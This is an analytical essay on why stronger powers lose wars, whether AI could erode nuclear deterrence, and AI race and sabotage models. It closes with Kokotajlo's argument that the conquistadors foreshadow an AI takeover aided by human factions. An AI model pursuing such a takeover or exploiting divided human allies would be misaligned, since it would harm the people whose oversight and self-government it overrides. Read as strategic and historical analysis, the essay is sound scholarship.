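Draws are harder to count because the result depends on whose aims are used and from what date. The Korean War was a draw in terms of territory. The UN side won if judged by its June 1950 aim of repelling the invasion, but lost if judged by its aim that October of unifying the country.

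## Why militarily stronger sides lose to opponents with more at stake

A government fighting for a limited aim can withdraw when the aim no longer justifies the lives and money lost, but people defending their own country usually can't. A much stronger army may therefore win nearly every battle and still withdraw without achieving its aim.

### Mack's argument about political will

France held Indochina for more than 60 years with a locally based army of about 15,000. After 1946 it fought the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, and by 1954 it had lost despite having nearly 200,000 troops there. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, attributed such defeats to the difference in what each side had at stake. The war was limited for the French, because the Viet Minh could not invade France, but close to total for the Vietnamese, who faced foreign occupation.

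A limited war competes for money and conscripts with everything else a country's people want. Opposition at home grows as the war takes more of both, even if the army is not losing. Only 3% of the French forces in Indochina fought at Dien Bien Phu in 1954, but their defeat ended the government's ability to send more troops. The French army destroyed the rebels' network in Algiers in 1957, but France still gave up Algeria in 1962, partly because the army's use of torture had turned many French people against the war.

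If the stronger army spreads out to control territory, guerrillas can overrun its small posts, but if it concentrates its forces, it leaves most of the country unguarded. Sending more troops helps with both problems but makes the war less popular at home.

A simple calculation, which is not Mack's, shows how the side that suffers more can outlast the other. Suppose each side gives up when its total losses reach the value it puts on winning. The occupier values the country at 100 and loses 10 a year. The inhabitants value independence at 1,000 and lose 40 a year. The inhabitants lose four times as much each year, but they can hold out for 25 years, while the occupier can hold out for only ten.

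The weaker side has to survive before its determination can help it win. Mack notes that European armies easily crushed colonial peoples who met them in open battle.

### Two centuries of unequal wars

In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) objected that Mack's explanation should apply equally in every period, but strong sides have done worse over time. He measured strength by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He then halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have commitments elsewhere, and kept the wars in which it was still at least five times the weaker side's. This left 197 wars between 1800 and 1998. The stronger side won 118 of the 152 that began before 1950 (78%) but only 21 of the 44 later ones with a recorded result (48%). Stalemates and unfinished wars count as failures for the stronger side.

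Arreguín-Toft argues that the result depends on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy aims to defeat the enemy's army, while an indirect one aims mainly to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare by the weak or what he calls barbarism by the strong, such as systematically killing civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76% of the time. When they used opposite approaches, it won 37% of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average instead of 2.7. Longer wars give the opposition that Mack described more time to grow.

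However, this explains little of the fall in the stronger side's success rate since 1950. Opposite approaches rose from about 10% of wars before 1950 to 22% afterwards. The stronger side succeeded in 76% of wars with similar approaches and 37% of those with opposite ones, so that shift would lower its overall success rate by about 5 percentage points. The rate actually fell by 30. Nationalism, foreign aid and the spread of cheap modern rifles may account for much of the rest.

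The list is also poor evidence about technology, because it measures strength only by population and number of soldiers. Japan counts as the weaker side against China in 1894, and so does Israel against its neighbours in 1967, although both had better-trained and better-organised forces. The list can show that the larger side does not always win, but not how often the side with better weapons loses.

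Some entries involve difficult judgements. A footnote classifies Vietnam as a war of opposite approaches, but the list marks it as one of same approaches. Results can also change after the list is finished. The list records Russia's war in Chechnya from 1994 to 1996 as a failure, but Russia went back in 1999 and reconquered the region. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft, 2005), the book that grew out of the article, uses the theory to explain how the United States won in Afghanistan in a few months, but the Taliban retook the country in 2021.

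### Do machines keep armies from knowing whom to fight?

Lyall and Wilson (2009), in *Rage Against the Machines*, studied 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, meaning wars in which rebels used guerrilla methods against a state. Each had at least 1,000 battle deaths. Great powers won 81% of them before the First World War and 40% afterwards.

Lyall and Wilson put much of the blame for strong armies' defeats by rebels on mechanisation. Nineteenth-century armies mostly lived off the land, so their soldiers got to know the villages. Modern soldiers ride in armoured vehicles and live on bases supplied from home, so they often cannot tell a guerrilla from a farmer. When they punish the wrong people, they drive others to join the rebels.

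After 1917, moving from the least mechanised quarter of armies to the most mechanised cut the chance of victory by about half, although the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 89%. Since 1945, states that used more than 25 helicopters have won four of 32 wars, while the others have won 41 of 103. This does not prove that the helicopters did harm, because governments may send them mainly to wars that are already hard. Foreign support for the rebels had a larger estimated effect than mechanisation, cutting the state's chance of victory by 87%. Being a foreign occupier cut it by 59%.

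Lyall and Wilson measure mechanisation by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the whole army before the war, which leaves out how the army used its forces. Van Wie, who studied American and British units in Iraq with Jacob Walden, argues that researchers should always consider mechanisation and the use of forces together. *Rage and the Machines?* (Mehrl, 2023) found no connection between mechanisation and the number of civilians killed from 1989 to 2016, which is hard to square with the idea that mechanised armies hit the wrong people more often. Lyall and Wilson's data clearly show that states have become worse at defeating guerrillas, but they don't clearly show that mechanisation is the main reason.

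### Vietnam and Afghanistan

The costs in the table come from the Congressional Research Service, which estimated in 2010 what each war had cost the United States in its most expensive year.

| War | American combat role | Peak number of US troops | US military deaths | Peak annual cost, share of US output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 1965–73 | about 540,000 | 58,000 | 2.3% |
| Iraq | 2003–11 | about 170,000 | 4,500 | 1.0% |
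| Afghanistan | 2001–21 | about 100,000 | 2,400 | 0.7% |

By Arreguín-Toft's measure, the United States and its allies were 53 times as strong as North Vietnam in 1965. They had far better aircraft, and the United States dropped about three times as many tonnes of bombs on Indochina as it had in the Second World War. From 1965 to 1968, the United States bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara eventually concluded that bombing could not achieve this.

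American firepower usually won the pitched battles, so North Vietnam put more effort into guerrilla war. Some marines lived in villages alongside local militia and protected the villages well, but extending this across the country would have taken years. The Phoenix programme, which killed or captured communist organisers, badly damaged the guerrillas' leadership. In early 1968 the communists suffered very heavy losses in the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks across South Vietnam. But the offensive turned American politics against the war, and Washington refused a request for another 200,000 troops.

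Vietnam's government later put communist military deaths at 1.1 million, or about 3% of the population of North and South together. The United States gave up after losing about 0.03% of its population, a hundredth of that share, which strongly supports Mack's argument. The North invaded the South with tanks in 1972, so Arreguín-Toft's further claim that American forces had militarily defeated it by 1969 is doubtful. The North invaded again in 1975 and captured Saigon. The Americans had left because of their politics, but the North still needed a large regular army to finish the war.

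In Afghanistan the technological gap was even wider. The Americans had satellites, armed drones and night-vision equipment, while the Taliban relied on rifles and homemade bombs. The United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months in late 2001. The Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, and fought for another 20 years. Brown University's Costs of War project puts the American cost at $2.3 trillion, including interest on the borrowed money. In 2020 the United States agreed to leave, and the Taliban entered Kabul in August 2021 after taking most of the provincial capitals in ten days. The Afghan government officially had about 300,000 soldiers and police, but many would not fight for it.

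### Iraq after 2003

American-led forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad three weeks later. About 140 American troops died before President George W. Bush declared major combat over on 1 May. More than 4,300 died in the following eight years.

Governing Iraq took far more people than defeating its army. A common rule of thumb is about 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 inhabitants, or 500,000 for Iraq's 25 million people. The coalition had fewer than 200,000 troops. In May 2003 it also dissolved the Iraqi army, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs.

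Lyall and Wilson compare two American divisions that occupied neighbouring parts of northern Iraq. The 4th Infantry Division had 17,000 soldiers and 1,690 tanks and other armoured vehicles. The 101st Airborne had 20,000 soldiers and 296 vehicles, mostly unarmoured, so it patrolled mainly on foot, 200 to 250 times a day. Local people gave the 101st no tips in May 2003 but about 370 a week by January 2004. It arrested 11 people a day, while the 4th arrested 33, many of them innocent. The 101st faced about five attacks a day, and the 4th had the highest known attack rate of any American division.

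The comparison is suggestive at best. The 4th Division's area included Saddam Hussein's home town of Tikrit, while the 101st's included Kurds who had their own fighters and mostly welcomed the Americans. A former chief of plans for the 101st also helped write the comparison. The 101st's success did not last. A smaller force replaced the division in Mosul in early 2004, and that November insurgents overran much of the city and most of its police fled.

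Violence fell sharply after 2007, when the United States sent about 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes, whose members knew who the insurgents were, changed sides. The Americans left in 2011, but in 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul and American forces returned. The United States got part of what it wanted, because it removed Saddam for good and the political system that replaced him has survived, but this took far more lives and money than the invasion alone.

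### Conquests that lasted

Strong states have often kept what they took, sometimes through extreme brutality. Russia fought the Muslim peoples of the northern Caucasus from 1830 to 1859. The fighters ambushed the Russians from Chechnya's forests, so the Russians cut down thousands of trees until they could bring heavy guns within range of the mountain strongholds. In South Africa, the British put Boer civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boer guerrillas surrendered in 1902. But Britain gave the Boers self-government within five years, and a former Boer general became prime minister of the new South African state in 1910.

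Brutality is an unreliable way to gain lasting political control. The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for nine years, in a war that killed perhaps a million Afghans, and then withdrew. Arreguín-Toft concludes that since 1945 barbarism has sometimes worked militarily but has always backfired when the aim was lasting political control. "Always" is too strong, since China crushed a Tibetan revolt in 1959 and still rules Tibet.

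An occupier may not need much violence if most people see no point in resisting. Mack observes that this was true in much of Nazi-occupied Europe until Germany began to lose the war. Germany took about a third of France's output during the occupation, so a conqueror can extract wealth from an industrial country. The Allied occupations of West Germany and Japan after 1945 met almost no armed resistance. Both countries had suffered total defeat, feared the Soviet Union and could expect to govern themselves again soon.

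### Would a state fighting for supremacy give up?

The United States could accept defeat in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan. A state that thought it was fighting for global supremacy might accept far greater losses and spending. The Second World War took about 36% of American output in its most expensive year, 16 times the share Vietnam took.

Mack's own exceptions support this objection. The Soviet Union quickly crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it feared losing control of eastern Europe. Mack also expected white settlers in Rhodesia and South Africa to fight harder than a distant colonial power, since they had their own position to lose. They held out for years but gave up power in Rhodesia in 1980 and in South Africa in 1994.

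Arreguín-Toft replies that American leaders came to believe their country's credibility depended on Vietnam, so they had more at stake than Mack's theory implies, yet they still withdrew. The reply is only partial because those leaders never thought the United States itself might fall.

The objection is therefore largely right about a war between two great powers. Both would have a great deal at stake, and Mack's cases give little reason to expect the stronger one to lose the will to fight first. They are more relevant to an occupation after the rival's armed forces have been defeated. The defeated country is much less of a threat, so the winner has less reason to continue the occupation, while the inhabitants still want their country back. A state that tried to rule the world would have this problem in many countries at once.

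The stronger side could avoid this problem by not occupying other states. It might only demand that they disarm and follow its foreign policy, and threaten to strike those that refused. It would gain a great deal, but the losers would keep their governments and most of their wealth.

### Could automation make occupation cheap?

Robots and surveillance could weaken Mack's argument by reducing the stronger side's losses. In the earlier example, if machines cut the occupier's losses from 10 a year to 2, it could stay for 50 years, and the inhabitants would have to give up after 25. In a big country, machines would also have to replace a very large number of people. By the rule of 20 per 1,000, occupying China, with its 1.4 billion people, would take 28 million soldiers and police. If machines let each of them do the work of ten, it would still take 2.8 million, about twice the number of Americans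 on active military duty.

No country has yet occupied another with mostly automated forces, so the evidence is indirect. From 2015 to 2020 the United States lost fewer than 25 soldiers a year in Afghanistan because it relied on aircraft, drones and Afghan troops. Low losses probably helped it stay so long, but the Taliban kept gaining ground.

The two divisions in Iraq also suggest that soldiers take greater risks when they learn more from local people. The 101st, which learned more, lost 84 soldiers, while the 4th lost 34. In 2009, before machines could translate conversations, recognise faces in a crowd or search millions of phone calls, Lyall and Wilson thought no technology could replace talking to people on foot. Yet phones seem to have helped even then. Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found in a 2015 study that insurgent violence in Iraq fell where mobile phone coverage expanded, perhaps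 because people could pass on tips safely and the authorities could listen in.

China's control of Xinjiang, a region with a large Muslim Uyghur population, is the most worrying example. The authorities combined cameras, checkpoints and software that flagged people as suspicious, and detained perhaps a million people from 2017 onwards. Organised violence there has almost stopped. But the state also advertised about 100,000 security jobs there in a single year. It had governed Xinjiang for decades and already had officials and informers in place, which a foreign conqueror would lack at the start.

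Israel relied more on machines to guard its fence around Gaza, including cameras, underground sensors and remotely operated machine guns. On 7 October 2023 the Palestinian group Hamas used cheap drones to knock out cameras and guns, broke through in dozens of places and, with its allies, killed about 1,200 people. Better machines might have stopped the attack, but the fence was only meant to keep people in. Ruling a territory also means collecting taxes, settling disputes and keeping factories running, which is very hard unless at least some residents cooperate.

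## Nuclear retaliation and attacks meant to stop a rival's lead

A state would have to deal with a rival's nuclear weapons before it could occupy that rival or even give it orders. A state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack has a second-strike capability. An enemy might destroy that state's army, navy and air force and still lose its own cities within hours.

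### Why superiority stops paying

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, breaks the link between military superiority and political gain. A state once had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could devastate the enemy's country, but when both sides have second-strike capability, even the weaker one can devastate the other. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explain that the outcome of a dispute then depends less on power than on which government cares more about the issue and will run a higher risk of nuclear war over it.

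Fearon's bargaining model shows how nuclear retaliation can cancel the bargaining advantage of military superiority. Suppose A has a 99% chance of winning a war over a prize worth 1. If the war costs each side 0.1, A expects to gain 0.89 by fighting, so it will reject any smaller share. If nuclear retaliation raises the cost to 5 for each side, each would rather accept any division than fight, even one that gave it nothing.

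Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, and that the United States and South Korea together are about 1,000 times as rich as North Korea. Neither advantage has given the richer side much control over what Russia or North Korea does on the issues they care about most. But a nuclear threat is believable only when the stakes are very high, so a state with a large lead in AI could still win many smaller disputes.

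### How complete a first strike must be

Suppose an attacker must find and destroy a country's 200 warheads. If it destroys 95% of them, ten are left, enough to hit ten cities. The last column of the table assumes that the attacker's chance of destroying each warhead doesn't depend on whether it destroys the others.

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number left | Chance that none is left |
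|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

In reality, many warheads travel together. If the 200 were split evenly among ten submarines and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each one, it would have a 60% chance of destroying them all. In the other 40% of cases, it would face at least 20 warheads.

Missile defence makes the task easier. If it stopped 80% of the ten surviving warheads, two would get through. Experts disagree about whether that would be good enough. Most academics who study the question think that even a few nuclear explosions would make victory meaningless. But American policy has long put more value on "damage limitation", because losing two cities is much less bad than losing 20. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question, since technology cannot determine how much damage a government would accept.

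### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of an arsenal to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound. The ocean is noisy and distorts sound in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they occasionally collide. AI might help searchers by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes. Underwater drones could then follow any submarine detected.

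Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new sensors to protect missile submarines more than they threaten them, because a navy can install and defend sensors much more easily near home than in distant waters. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in defended areas called bastions, where their own forces can hunt intruders. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean to hide in. A navy can also jam the sensors searching for its submarines, or confuse them by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers.

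Forecasts differ widely. The Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent* (2020) concluded that nuclear-armed submarines were likely to lose their advantages within about 30 years. In September 2025 an article from City St George's, a university in London, warned that AI and new sensors could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. Asia Times reports Chinese claims that a new detection system could reduce enemy submarines' chance of survival to 5%. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute in London reply that this would take layers of connected sensors and a lot of data on each submarine. Even if the claim were true, the first row of the table covers 5% survival.

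Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, looked at the main technologies for detecting submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. Only the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improved detection. Sanchez found the gains gradual and thinks a serious threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Submarines may also become harder to find, since simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) suggest that warming water will shorten the range of sonar in most areas.

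Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more worried. He thinks AI could make engineering so cheap that a leading state could cover the Earth with radar and laser satellites. Radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and in clear weather some lasers can detect a submarine up to 200 metres down. Pimpale's argument works only if money is the main obstacle, because adding satellites would not help radar find a submarine whose wake it can't distinguish from ordinary waves.

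Perhaps the biggest uncertainty is how fast undersea sensing will improve. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper OpenAI published in February, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes the field advance ten times as fast. By 2040 it would have made a century's worth of progress. The last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but sensing would already be 50 years ahead of what its designers had to expect by the end of its service life.

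The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, but it shows how much the reassuring studies depend on technology advancing at its normal pace. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, which would become at least two years if progress were ten times faster. However, the scenario speeds up only the search for submarines. AI could also improve decoys and jamming, although a navy cannot easily rebuild the hull of a submarine already at sea. The searching side would also still have to build the new sensors and put them in the water, probably within reach of an enemy trying to destroy them.

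### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels or under bridges and move at night or under cloud. An attacker has to find every truck deep inside enemy territory and hit them all at nearly the same time. AI is well suited to part of the search, because the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and software trained on pictures of the trucks could search the images much faster. Pimpale adds that radar satellites work at night and through cloud.

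The truck can also move after a satellite has seen it. According to Pimpale, a missile fired on a low path from a submarine can travel 2,000 km in ten minutes. In that time a truck driving at 60 km/h could reach any point within 10 km, an area of about 310 square kilometres. At 90 km/h the area is more than twice as large. Roads limit where the truck can go, and the attacker may be able to correct the missile's course in flight. But a faster truck is still harder to hit, and it costs much less than a satellite.

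Lalwani mentions other cheap countermeasures, such as nets over roads and decoy trucks. In a crisis, the defender could shoot down satellites to create gaps in surveillance. Countries that are behind in AI can do most of these things, which is a strong point in favour of Lalwani and Winter-Levy's view. But the defender has to do them in time. Winter-Levy notes that if AI suddenly let the United States find launchers in data it already had, other countries might not know anything had changed.

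### Cutting off command

An attacker might instead try to stop the order to retaliate. Some command bunkers are around 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker knows where they are. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft, so disabling one or two would not be enough.

Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear retaliation, and the one Winter-Levy finds hardest to judge. An attacker might delay the order to retaliate long enough to destroy more of its rival's weapons. But it couldn't realistically test the attack first, because breaking into a rival's nuclear network could look like the start of a war. Pimpale doubts that AI could simply take over a launch warning system, but thinks it might find flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay the people using it.

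Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make attacking the leadership less useful, but they also increase the danger that a false alarm or mistake leads to a nuclear launch.

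### Shooting down what is left

A defender against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect them, work out their paths and hit them while they travel at about 20 times the speed of sound. The missiles can release decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. AI could help tell warheads from decoys, but rivals have good reason to hide or falsify the data it would learn from. Rivals could also avoid the defences with weapons such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to travel thousands of kilometres.

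Pimpale thinks AI could change the cost-exchange ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, defending is hopeless. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still costs $1 million, the defender can afford to stop every missile the rival builds. But this calculation doesn't account for where the interceptors would be. Pimpale's system would keep tens of thousands of them circling the Earth in low orbits, so most would be in the wrong place when the missiles took off. If only one in a hundred were close enough, stopping each missile would again require $10 million worth of interceptors.

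Such a system would also take years to build, and its targets could watch the construction. Pimpale replies that a rival might run out of money first if it responded by building more missiles. His argument therefore depends on a lead in AI that lasts long enough to complete several enormous projects, and he does not expect AI to cut costs this much until the mid-2030s.

A leader would also have to trust the whole plan without having tested it. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon would believe it and risk the country by acting on it. Pimpale thinks that very accurate missiles with small warheads could make the decision easier by reducing deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. That might weaken a moral objection, but it would not make the intelligence more certain. Retaliation is therefore likely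 to remain possible if AI improves gradually. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that there could be dangerous periods if AI improves much faster than rivals can adapt.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

A government that expects such a window to open may attack first. This would be a preventive attack, made because the enemy is expected to grow stronger, and its motive is the problem of untrustworthy promises that Fearon described. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state's bid for dominance through AI, and states that knew this would not make the attempt. The rivals might start by spying and secretly spoiling the training of a model, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb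 the data centres.

Nuclear deterrence only requires a state to hit back after an attack, while MAIM requires it to notice a dangerous project and stop it in time. Pimpale thinks sabotage would work only if it came early, because by the time the lead is large, the leader has already trained its most capable systems. But early on, rivals have little evidence that a project is dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they can count missiles, and that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

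It is also unclear whether sabotage would do enough damage, since a company can keep copies of a model in several places and rebuild a data centre. The two countries most likely to be targets, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computer research, though they add that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962.

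A rough calculation shows why open attacks are less likely than secret ones. Suppose a government would lose 100 if its rival came to dominate it and 1,000 in a nuclear war. It thinks the rival's project has a 20% chance of bringing dominance, and an attack has a 50% chance of stopping the project. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 20% × 50% × 100, or 10. Bombing a data centre with a 5% risk of nuclear war adds an expected loss of 50, so the government would be better off not bombing. Secret sabotage with a 0.5% risk adds an expected loss of 5, so it would be worthwhile. Even if the government were certain that the project would bring dominance, bombing would only break even.

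The need for sabotage also depends on whether nuclear deterrence survives. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) argues that if deterrence survives, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the other states, but if it fails, states that are losing will take very dangerous steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

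### The "Suicide Region" model

States might also race to finish first even if they think the technology could ruin everyone. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that are close to building AGI. The first to deploy it is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of the prize, S the share of it that the follower keeps, π the chance that the AGI is safe, D the harm that each side suffers if it isn't, and I the leader's cost of deploying it. On average they get

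leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term, (1 − π)D, is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

(1 − 2S)πV > I

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, deploying it means a loss of 10, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each side.

| Follower's share | Leader gets | Follower gets | Better choice |
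|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −30 | −100 | Lead |
| 20% | −46 | −84 | Lead |
| 40% | −62 | −68 | Lead |
| 45% | −66 | −64 | Follow |

In the first three rows, a state would rather lead than follow even though leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had deployed AGI. Tan calls this range of conditions the "suicide region". A bigger catastrophe does not discourage either state from trying to lead, because if D rises from 500 to 5,000, each side loses another 900 and the gap between them stays the same.

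The cancellation does not depend on the winner taking everything. It happens whatever the follower's share, as long as a catastrophe is equally likely and equally bad for both sides whoever leads. The pressure to race does depend on that share. In this example it disappears once the follower keeps about 44% of the prize. By Tan's formula, the share that removes the suicide region for a prize of any size is

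S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D)

which is about 48% here and always less than half. A small consolation prize would therefore not be enough. But the required share falls when deployment is expensive. If it cost 40 instead of 10, a follower's share of 25% would end the race for a prize of 100.

Tan sets S near zero because he assumes that AGI would give its owner complete dominance, which is the point in dispute. If nuclear deterrence survived, the follower would keep its territory and government. Anyone who counts those as part of the prize should set S well above zero.

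The model also assumes that the rival will deploy, so it compares leading only with following. If both sides held back, each would get zero, which is better than any outcome in the table. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation can last if the expected harm from unsafe AI is greater than the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while his covers a race already under way. He agrees that reliable inspections could let both sides wait while AGI was still distant, but a state that learned its rival was about to finish building it might rush to deploy first.

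A state has more reason to race if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. Suppose it thinks its AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. The expected loss from a catastrophe is then no longer the same whichever side leads. If D, the loss from a catastrophe, is 500, the difference adds 50 to the value of leading. This addition grows with D, so the government most afraid of a catastrophe may be the most eager to race.

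### Does racing itself make war more likely?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is a mistake even for the likely winner, partly because it makes nuclear war more likely. Swarms of autonomous weapons could do great damage without crossing an obvious nuclear line, until the victim threatened to respond with force. Better intelligence could make a first strike look possible, and a government that merely suspected its rival could carry one out might prepare to launch at the first ambiguous warning. Faster, AI-assisted decisions would leave less time to call the other side. A race would make these risks worse by increasing distrust and leaving less time to reach agreements.

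Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate the choice with a simple game. If both states hold back, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Supporters of racing might give each state 2 if both race, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower this to 1 because of the risks. Each state still does better by racing whatever the other does, so their argument also depends on the prize for racing alone being smaller than it looks. If that prize were 2 instead of 4, neither state would have a reason to break a mutual agreement to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a smaller prize partly because rivals could steal the leader's models.

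The "Triple Risk" paper of October 2026, by the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall, adds that AI makes a rival's strength harder to judge, which is one of the obstacles to a settlement in Fearon's model. A weaker state might also hand launch decisions to machines for fear of losing its weapons before anyone could give the order. But Rendall and colleagues think AI could reduce the risk of war by helping to monitor arms control agreements or correcting human misjudgements. Nobody has measured which effect would be larger.

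Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who are more confident that deterrence will hold, agree that protecting it could be dangerous. Trucks carrying missiles have more accidents when they drive faster, and letting junior officers launch missiles increases the number of people who could do so by mistake. An AI race could also start a war over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and which China claims as its own. The more the US and Chinese governments believe that AI will decide which of them dominates, the harder it will be for either to back down in a crisis there.

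## Wars in which technology did decide the outcome

Few states can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Most weaker sides in history had no comparable deterrent, and some lost their independence within a few years to smaller forces with better weapons. These defeats are the best historical evidence for the view that a lead in AI would be decisive. But the winners often had other help, and some took far less than they could have.

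### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 Spaniards. Two years later he took the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, a city of perhaps a quarter of a million people. The Spaniards had steel, horses, crossbows, guns and ocean-going ships. The Aztecs wore cotton armour and fought with blades of volcanic glass. People in the Middle East had by then been making iron weapons for more than 2,500 years, so this was one of the widest technological gaps between any two armies.

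Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, argues that this gap made a European conquest inevitable sooner or later. The Spaniards were nearly invincible on open ground, and in one campaign they fought for several weeks before losing a man. They were much weaker in narrow places. When the Aztecs drove them out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, 400 to 600 Spaniards and at least 1,000 of their local allies died on the causeways.

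The Spaniards' local allies did most of the fighting against the Aztecs. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, considers the conquest impossible without them. The city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, provided tens of thousands of warriors, food, and a refuge after the Spaniards' defeat in 1520. Cortés counted about 900 Spaniards before the final attack. Even with only 20,000 allies, they would have made up less than 5% of the army. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, writes that local people saw the conflict as a civil war in which the Spaniards played a secondary part.

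Townsend replies that technology kept the allies loyal. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first and changed sides after he burned more than ten of their villages. Other towns joined him when ships brought more men, horses and gunpowder. Smallpox also helped him when it reached Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor.

The Aztecs adapted quickly but had little time. They made extra-long spears to use against horsemen, steered their canoes in zigzags to avoid gunfire, and lured two Spanish boats into shallow water. They also captured a cannon, but they had no ammunition for it and sank it in the lake.

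Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he met the Inca emperor Atahualpa in Peru in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war and had some 40,000 soldiers nearby, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, so he felt safe. The Spaniards ambushed and captured him, collected a huge ransom, and executed him. They took the capital, Cuzco, in 1533 with local allies.

The Incas had longer to adapt than the Aztecs. *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024), a review of eight recent books, mentions that the Incas captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder. In 1536 they besieged Cuzco for months and destroyed several Spanish columns in mountain gorges. An independent Inca state survived in the forest until 1572, but it never won back the empire.

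Spain ruled both countries for nearly 300 years, which is about as close to a winner-take-all outcome as any conqueror has come. But according to ICT News, Restall stresses that controlling even the core areas took decades. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century.

### Kokotajlo's reading of the conquests

Daniel Kokotajlo, who withdrew his argument about gradual progress in AI, still regards the conquistadors as a precedent for an AI takeover. He cites them against the view that an AI project would need more power than the rest of the world combined, since Cortés and Pizarro won with a tiny fraction of their opponents' strength.

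The usual objection is that the Spaniards had local help. In a comment on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a forum discussion of Bostrom's book, Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, one of them advised by the AI. Carballo's account fits this well. In it, the allies expected the Spaniards to rule as the Aztecs had, by collecting tribute and leaving local politics alone, and badly misjudged what Spain would do once it had won.

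Another objection is that disease had already broken these societies. Kokotajlo answers that even an empire that had lost 90% of its strength would have been far stronger than a few hundred Spaniards. This answer assumes the survivors could still organise an army, which is doubtful if an epidemic had killed their leaders. But 90% is too high for 1521, since most of the deaths came in the following decades.

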